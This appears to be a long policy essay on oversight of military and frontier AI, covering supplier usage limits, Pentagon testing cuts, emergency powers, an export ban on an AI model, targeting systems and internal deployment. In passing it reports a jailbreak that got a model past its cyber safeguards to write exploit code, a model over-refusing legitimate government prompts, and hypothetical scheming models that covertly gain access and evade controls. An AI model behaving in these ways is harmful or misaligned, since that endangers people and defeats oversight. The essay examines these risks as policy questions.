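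The Department also had a practical argument, since having to call a supplier for an exception during a battle would work poorly. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with President Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

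A 2025 incident lends the worry some support. The commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. There is no evidence that anyone intended the refusals, but unintended refusals could also endanger soldiers.

The argument for suppliers' limits is that they may be the only outside check before harm occurs. A developer knows a lot about how its model fails, and a promise to stay within the law is only as strict as the law. The most specific American rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Department can rewrite. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so,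 Anthropic's limits would have ruled out little that the Department wanted to do. The Department could reply that it was defending the principle that elected officials should set such limits.

Limits set by suppliers were a weak form of oversight even before the dispute. Anthropic had expertise but couldn't see what officials asked Claude to do, and it depended on the Department for revenue. Its main power was to refuse a contract, which matters less when competitors will sign. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of the break. When an Anthropic executive asked about an operation, the Department used the question as evidence against the company, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask.

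The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Judge Lin wrote that the Department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei offered to help the Department move to another supplier. They disagree about whether the government may also penalise a supplier that refuses its terms. Democratic control of the military justifies the Department in rejecting Anthropic's conditions, but it is a much weaker justification for telling every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company, particularly as Congress had not voted on either the limits or the clause that replaced them.

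### NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts

In June 2026 President Trump extended the Department's approach to other national security agencies. His memorandum, NSPM-11, requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

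Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a company can't avoid it by selling through a partner. Agency heads can make temporary exceptions for reasons such as operational needs or testing.

The rule against remote control is sensible, since an army shouldn't depend on software that a supplier can switch off. It doesn't clearly forbid a usage policy like Anthropic's, which gave the company no way to switch the software off. But Nguyen and Horowitz describe the termination rule as covering companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memorandum partly supports this reading, since one of its policies is to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". But a company that refused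 to help with illegal surveillance would be following another of the memorandum's policies.

This vagueness probably favours the agencies, because a supplier that guesses wrong could lose its contracts. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, which might make the rule clearer.

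### The Responsible AI audit

If suppliers can't set limits, more depends on the Department's own reviewers. GAO audited the Department's Responsible AI programme from September 2024 to October 2026, in response to a provision in a Senate committee report. It also surveyed ten parts of the Department, including the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Special Operations Command, about one AI system each. The systems included weapons for recognising targets and countering camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

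GAO says the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

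The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the Department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the Department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, struggled to get examples of good practice from others while setting up its governance. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter, and GAO thinks it could lapse again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

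EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four of the ten survey respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the Department's Responsible AI tenets. Four had not identified any operational risks. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.

The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If other services have the same problem, the Department lacks these tools on the networks where it keeps some of its most dangerous systems. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

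GAO cautions that ten answers can't represent the whole Department. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the new AI strategy, so practice may have changed since. A system with no requirements that match the tenets might still be tested well under other rules. The vacancies and missed meetings are firmer evidence, since they concern the central office, and the Department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing problem.

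The CDAO's independence is also limited. According to CDAO officials, its Responsible AI Division had to both build trust through rigorous assessment and testing and speed up adoption by easing policy barriers. In August 2025 the Department made the CDAO report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary. Michael, who holds that post of Under Secretary, therefore supervised the office in charge of Responsible AI while negotiating with Anthropic over limits on military AI.

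GAO is independent of the Department and had access to its officials and documents, but it can only make recommendations. It earlier advised the Department to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Department partly agreed, and GAO still listed the recommendation as open in September 2025. In its latest report, GAO suggests that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out earlier recommendations like this one.

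### The operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It is part of the Department, but Congress made it independent of the services that develop and buy weapons. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, and major weapon programmes generally cannot enter full production until the director has reported on their tests. The office is therefore closer to an outside overseer than the CDAO is.

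In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number had risen to 45 by September. The office oversaw 173 weapon programmes in 2025, down from 265 the year before. Each civilian post therefore covered about 2.1 programmes before the cuts and 3.8 at the September staffing level. This is only a rough measure of workload, because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military personnel.

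Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, mergers or cancellation. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for the previous four years, so normal turnover probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects between January and June 2026. The office's staff said they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A stopped support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and losing secure workspace made it harder to oversee tests involving classified information.

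Fast-track, or "middle-tier", weapons programmes get the least attention. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes, although the office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. These programmes are outside its formal mandate, and its staff fear that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for other weapons.

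GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. Its audit covered weapons in general, so it can't show how well the office tests AI. But in the reorganisation, the office closed a directorate that dealt with emerging technologies and created new units for cyber and space.

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He later defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Waiting years for a weapon also endangers soldiers, and a cheap drone that sometimes fails to take off may be better than none. The argument is weaker for software that identifies targets, because a fault that testers miss becomes an operational risk, and civilians bear some of that risk.

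Congress asked the office to report within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations law on how the reorganisation had affected testing. In May 2026 the office had still not submitted it.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the 2023 version, most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before the armed forces field them, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering.

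The officials must check that the weapon leaves room for the human judgment the directive requires, that the testing plans are adequate, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before the weapon is fielded, they also check whether it has performed reliably in realistic conditions. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that shoot down incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need.

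Senior review happens early enough to prevent harm, but it is internal compliance because everyone who conducts it works for the Department. It also does not cover tools that recommend targets for a person to approve, such as Maven. Congress has some outside visibility into the process, because the Department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026, followed by yearly reviews. Crowell & Moring wrote in June that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. No text or announcement of the update seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the Department missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to Bot Mutiny. Outsiders cannot tell whether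 the command's weapons will have to pass the 2023 review or a different one.

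## Emergency and wartime powers

Urgency is a common reason for skipping review. For example, the Department of Defense's rules let its Deputy Secretary waive senior review of an autonomous weapon that troops urgently need. Emergency powers apply the same reasoning to whole governments, which gain authority or suspend rules by declaring or invoking an emergency or war.

Emergency powers are meant to end, unlike standing exemptions such as the EU AI Act's exclusion of military AI, which apply in peacetime and have no end date. Supporters of an emergency power can therefore argue that the public gives up ordinary review only temporarily, and critics can check whether that review resumed.

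Emergency powers sometimes tighten control over AI rather than loosen it. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force one of the world's most capable models offline, a far stricter measure than its ordinary AI rules allowed.

### The emergency statutes

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to stop emergencies from dragging on. Becky Little writes on History.com that a Senate committee had found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including a bank emergency from 1933. The Act ended all four and set rules for new ones. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), the president must publish a proclamation, send it to Congress and name the laws he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he publishes a renewal.

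Congress can end an emergency sooner, but since 1985 this has taken a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 President Trump vetoed a resolution to end his emergency at the Mexican border, and the House failed to override him.

The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out that the Act doesn't specify what powers an emergency gives the president. Those powers are scattered across other laws, on subjects as minor as dumping garbage at sea. The most used of these laws is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. President Biden applied it to AI in a 2023 order that relied partly on an emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who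 trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but renewed the cyber emergency in March 2026.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies put government orders first and lets agencies demand information from industry. Biden's executive order on AI used the second power to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. The Department of Defense threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026. Neither step needed a declared emergency, because for most purposes the Act requires only a finding about national defence. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done more than 50 times.

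Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, including dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses (Fergusson and Kerr 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Congress repeatedly let the main export control law lapse, and presidents kept the rules in force by declaring emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the rules a permanent basis, but President Trump still renewed the 2001 emergency in August 2025.

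| Power | What starts it | What ends it | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | A public proclamation by the president | A year without renewal, or a joint resolution | Congress, and courts that review the powers used |
| Defense Production Act | A finding that national defence requires it | Expiry of the powers, unless Congress renews them | Congress at each renewal, and courts |
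| Export control letter | A private letter from the Commerce Department | A decision by the same department | Courts, on narrow grounds |

The export control letter has the fewest checks in the table, and it is the one the government used against an AI model.

### The Fable 5 ban

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

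At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the order did not specify the security concern.

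The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blames the company's "recklessness" for the order.

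Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw it found. Anthropic says many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But it named the models, several of them from competitors, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government published no comparable evidence. If Anthropic is right, the ban removed very little danger, because attackers could have used another model. The government might reply that it had to act before anyone could run such comparisons, and that the jailbreak might have led to worse ones. Those reasons would justify a pause of a few days more easily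 than nearly three weeks.

### Is using a model an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Department uses to notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time export controls had restricted access to an AI model.

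Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but covered nearly every foreigner. It also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The harder legal question is whether anything was exported. Sending someone abroad a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be an export. But a user of Fable 5 only sends prompts to Anthropic's servers and receives answers, never the weights. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt qualifies, since the Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules and has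 said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

The Department could answer that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reconstructing a program's human-written source code from the version a computer runs. Engineers can do that with effort, but the rules on releases to foreigners still exclude the runnable version.

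Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might be an export. That theory supports blocking dangerous answers, but it supports blocking all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, which was in dispute. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

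### Who could contest the ban

A statute in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's main provisions on public comment and court review. Courts generally still hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory authority, but these are harder to win. Most of the people the order named were foreigners living abroad, who had little prospect of suing because they generally can't invoke the US Constitution.

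Anthropic negotiated, but one of its American customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to its platform. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

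In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions, though their letter had no power to compel an answer. They asked what technical tests supported the order, whether the Department had evaluated other models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access.

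The ban was a form of oversight in which the government was independent of Anthropic and had plenty of power to compel it. The government's access and expertise are more doubtful, since it acted on another company's findings three days after the release. Oversight of the Commerce Department was weaker in all four respects. Outsiders had no evidence to examine and no published standard to apply, and nobody outside the executive could reverse the order quickly. Anthropic said it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

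### How the ban ended

On 26 June the Department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a letter that also gave access to those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's. The Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

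Lutnick wrote that, as part of the settlement, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also refuses more harmless requests.

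Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export. The government kept a power that no court had confirmed, and a promise about future models that it might not have obtained without the ban. Short emergency measures often escape review this way because they end before the lawsuit does.

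Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies for a flawed model and so resorts to blunt orders and closed-door pressure. Pressure can be even harder to contest than an order, because a request leaves a customer with nothing to challenge in court. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the ban came before the government's new voluntary testing process could have started, and describes Congress as "missing in action".

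### The ratchet debate

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether emergency measures outlast emergencies. According to the ratchet theory, each crisis expands government power, which never quite returns to its old level.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency, because it has better information and can act faster. Deference will produce some mistakes, but judges make mistakes too, and a judge who wrongly blocks a security measure may get people killed. Posner and Vermeule also question the claim that emergency powers work like a ratchet, asking what mechanism would keep power moving in only one direction. Americans have more civil liberties than they had in 1800, despite a civil war and two world wars, and courts have usually reasserted themselves once the danger passed.

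Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), worries about normalisation, in which officials and the public get used to emergency measures, the next crisis starts from the new baseline, and the line between emergency and ordinary law fades. Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948. Britain passed a temporary law against terrorism in 1974, renewed it for a quarter of a century, and then replaced it with a permanent one. Gross proposes that officials who truly need to break the law do so openly and ask the public to forgive them afterwards, which keeps the law itself unchanged.

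The Brennan Center's list, which dates every emergency declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, offers a partial test. The first 89 emergencies run from November 1979 to July 2025.

| Status in June 2026 | Number | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Formally ended | 34 | 4.4 years |
| Renewed since July 2025 | 44 | About 12 years so far |
| No formal ending or renewal listed | 11 | Not calculated |

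Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act of 1976 because it was alarmed to find four old emergencies still in effect. Thirteen of the 44 national emergencies now in effect began in 2006 or earlier, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. In August 2025, President Trump renewed the emergency declared over the attacks of September 2001.

The pace of new emergency declarations has also risen. A New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term from 1981 to early 2025. Lawfare calculated that President Trump was on course to issue six and a half times as many emergency orders outside the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in his second term as the average for a presidential term this century.

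These figures support Gross's view on duration. A president must publish a notice each year to continue an emergency, and presidents publish it. The figures are much weaker evidence for a ratchet, because most of the 44 emergencies are the basis for sanctions on foreign governments or groups. An emergency over North Korea may have lasted since 2008 because North Korea has remained dangerous. Other emergencies ended when their cause went away, as the one over apartheid South Africa did in 1991.

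Posner and Vermeule can also point to a recent case. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, and the president ended tariffs that rested on several declared emergencies. He still renewed the emergency over trade deficits the following month. The court did put an end to the tariffs, but it took ten months.

The shortest emergencies suggest that emergency powers end sooner when they affect people who can easily complain. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush suspended a law on builders' wages in the storm area. Unions and members of both parties objected, and he restored the law within eight weeks. Congress passed the resolution that ended the Covid emergency after nearly every voter had lived with it for three years. Americans notice a pay cut or a closed school more than a frozen foreign bank account. The Fable 5 ban fits this pattern,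 since it hurt paying American customers and lasted 18 days. A wartime suspension of reviews for a targeting tool would hurt no one who could easily complain, so it would be more likely to persist.

### An emergency rule with conditions

A government can relax review in an emergency without giving up the means to restore it. On 16 March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell Covid antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without prior authorisation. Companies had to check the accuracy of their own tests, notify the FDA and label the tests as unreviewed.

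More than 100 tests reached the market, and many were poor. Some sellers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their tests. On 4 May the agency began requiring commercial manufacturers to submit their accuracy data and apply for authorisation within ten business days. It also set minimum standards under which a test should detect at least 90% of past infections and give a negative result for at least 95% of people who had never had the virus.

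Even those standards were modest. If 50 people in 1,000 have had Covid, a test that just meets the standards will detect 45 of them but also wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950, so around half the positive results will be false. A test well below the standards could lead a nurse to believe she was immune when she wasn't.

Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for these tests, conceded in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021 that the March policy was flawed and concluded that tests should not reach the market without authorisation. But the FDA corrected the policy in seven weeks because it knew from notifications who was selling which tests and had kept the power to remove them. Government scientists and university laboratories also bought the kits and measured their accuracy themselves.

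Emergency authorisations for tests and other products remained valid after the public health emergency expired in May 2023. This fits the pattern Gross describes of emergency rules outlasting the emergency, though by then companies had to supply evidence to use the authorisations.

An army could put an AI tool into service on similar terms by registering it with a reviewer and handing over test results within weeks. The comparison with blood tests is limited, though, because a university can't buy a copy of Maven to measure its error rate, and a doctor can repeat a doubtful test.

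### Maven and the school in Minab

In wartime, most outside checks on military AI happen after the harm is done. The US campaign against Iran in 2026 is the largest known test of those checks.

Some facts are fairly well established. US forces used Maven in the campaign, and the strike on the girls' school in Minab came on the first day, 28 February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the strike killed about 120 children. According to press accounts, the school was next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, in a building that once belonged to the base.

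The dispute is over what part software played. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. If a database still listed the school as part of the base, Maven could have displayed the record as Palantir designed it to, and the officers using it could have trusted it too quickly. An outdated paper target list could have caused the same strike. AI would matter mainly if the pace it allowed left nobody time to check the record against recent satellite images, and more directly if the software itself had proposed the building or ranked it highly.

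Maven's logs could probably settle much of this. An investigator would want to know whether the system nominated the school, how old the record was, who checked it and for how long, and whether anyone saw a warning. The Department of Defense, which holds the logs, opened an investigation but had not released the findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Even a supplier can lack this information. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

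Wartime secrecy justifies some of the delay, because the findings might reveal how American forces choose targets. It doesn't explain why the Department could not publish a short account of the cause, as it has done before. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Department first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake within three weeks, after journalists had visited the site and interviewed the family. Kabul was an easier case because it involved a single strike and reporters could work far more freely there than in wartime Iran.

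Of the four parts of oversight, access was the most obviously missing after Minab, followed by independence, because the Department was investigating itself. Congress can subpoena the findings, but a subpoena generally needs the support of a committee's chair or majority. Letters from individual members had not produced the findings.

### Targeting systems in Gaza

The most detailed public account of AI targeting comes from Israel's war in Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the Lavender system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

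According to the officers, the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. That rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was male. They said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant.

The Israeli army disputes this. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The six anonymous officers may have exaggerated or known only about their own units, but they gave specific figures, and the army did not publish records disproving them.

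Commanders, not software, also decided to accept a fixed number of civilian deaths. A review of Lavender's accuracy alone would therefore miss much of what the officers described. Reviewers would also need access to the rules that commanders set.

Israel's main check after a strike is its Military Advocate General, whose lawyers can open criminal investigations. The same office advises the army on targeting, so it may have to judge strikes carried out on its own advice. No outside body seems to have examined Lavender's records.

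In 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The report prompted Microsoft to review its business records and cut off some of the unit's services. The company could stop a use once it knew about it, but it learned of this one from journalists.

### The civilian-harm offices

Before the Iran war, the United States had begun to assemble staff for this kind of investigation. In 2022, after the Kabul strike and press investigations of earlier air strikes, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan put specialists in military commands, created a Pentagon office to coordinate them, and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study what went wrong in past strikes. Congress wrote the centre into law that December.

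Under Hegseth, the Department moved in early 2025 to close the office and the centre. By statute, the Secretary cannot abolish the centre on his own, but most of the posts dealing with civilian harm were reportedly gone by the time of the Iran war.

The offices that were cut had much of the Department's expertise in tracing how a strike went wrong, and they could have kept the records that a congressional committee or an inspector general would later need. The Department selected targets faster than ever after it lost many of the people trained to identify mistaken ones. However, the offices handled internal compliance and had no power over commanders. A defender of the cuts could also say that commanders and their lawyers already have a duty to protect civilians, and that extra staff slow down operations.

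## Secrecy inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies keep much of their most powerful AI secret. Armed forces can argue that secrecy protects their soldiers, but these companies usually have no war or state secret that requires it. Their staff generally use a new model before anyone outside can examine it, and the company may never release it.

### Internal deployment

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. For example, a newly trained model is still in development while researchers test what it can do. Once engineers rely on it to write the company's software, the company has deployed it internally, and once customers can use it, the company has released it. The line between development and internal deployment is blurry, because engineers who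 use a model for real work also find its faults, and the change need not happen on a particular day.

Much internal use of unreleased models has low stakes, such as summarising meetings, but other internal uses can have higher stakes than anything the company sells. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch what gets through, but their own researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

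Internal models can also have more access than public chatbots, which can't change their developer's servers. An internal model may be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite its instructions, so a careless prompt or a disloyal engineer could do a lot of damage.

Companies also use their models to help build the next ones. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A fault in a model that helps train its successor could pass into a product that millions of people use.

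*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. Its main concern is "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A scheming model that did AI research could gain access and resources without anyone noticing. The primer also warns that a company whose AI speeds up AI development might accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions before governments realised.

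These scenarios are hypothetical, and a company has advantages in managing internal use. It knows who its users are, can log what they do and can switch the model off. It also has a reason to be careful, because a model that damaged its servers would harm the company first. These advantages make an accident less likely but do little to limit its severity, and self-interest is a weaker protection when the harm would fall on outsiders. Kwon and Casper add that competition pushes companies to put models to work quickly, even if that means accepting greater security risks.

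### Which internal uses the law covers

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill. They found that the rules are often unclear about whether they cover internal use, that they assess models at set points even though internal models keep changing, and that regulators have no independent way to learn which internal models exist. They trace all three gaps to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes a product before selling it and that the danger starts with the sale.

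The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think these rules cover most internal deployment. The Act treats supplying an AI system "for own use" as putting it into service, and Recital 97 says that a company which builds its own model into such a system should count as having placed the model on the market.

Under Recital 97, however, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes code for the company's products is probably essential in this sense. It is less clear whether a model that runs experiments for a future product is. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach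 the market. EU coverage of internal deployment is therefore less certain than Kwon and Casper suggest.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in early 2025 and found that most could be read as using "deploy" to mean more than public or commercial release. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*), both enacted since then, rule out that reading by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

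Instead, the two laws have separate duties for internal use. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's controls. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively".

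These duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used all its models internally would not have to publish a framework or to report on its internal use, even if it had the most capable model in the world. It would have to report only the most serious incidents.

New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It might not cover a model developed and used only in a San Francisco office, though one employee using the model in Manhattan could be enough for the law to apply.

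Both laws also include exceptions that cover national security work. They exclude risks from lawful federal activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

Kwon and Casper suggest that legislators could base duties on what an internal system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Such duties would fit the stakes well, but regulators would depend on the company's own description of the system. A limit on the computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to check, but it could catch a harmless model that summarises every meeting and miss a dangerous one that runs rarely.

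### Models that keep changing

Suppose a large developer in California finishes training a model in January. Its engineers start to rely on the model in February, the company lets the model launch training runs in April, and customers get access in September. The EU column below assumes the company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

| Event | EU rules | California and New York |
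|---|---|---|
| February: engineers rely on the model | Duties apply if this counts as placing it on the market | The company follows its own review process if it considers the use extensive |
| April: the model can start training runs | If the rules apply, the company reassesses when it judges the change material | Any new risk assessment goes into the next confidential summary |
| September: customers get the model | The company gives regulators a detailed report | The company publishes a transparency report |

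The change in April may well raise the stakes more than the release in September, but it triggers the least disclosure. The EU code handles this better than the state laws because it lists access to additional tools as a reason to update an assessment. Even so, under the code the company itself judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. Under the state laws, the company writes its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures.

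Small changes can add up without any of them looking material. If training improved a model by 1% a day on some measure, a company might reasonably call each day's change trivial, but after 60 days the model would be about 82% better.

### What regulators can find out

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. Regulators can often demand detailed information about a model, but only if they already know that it exists and that the law covers it. An internal model, unlike a product, has no outside users to complain about it.

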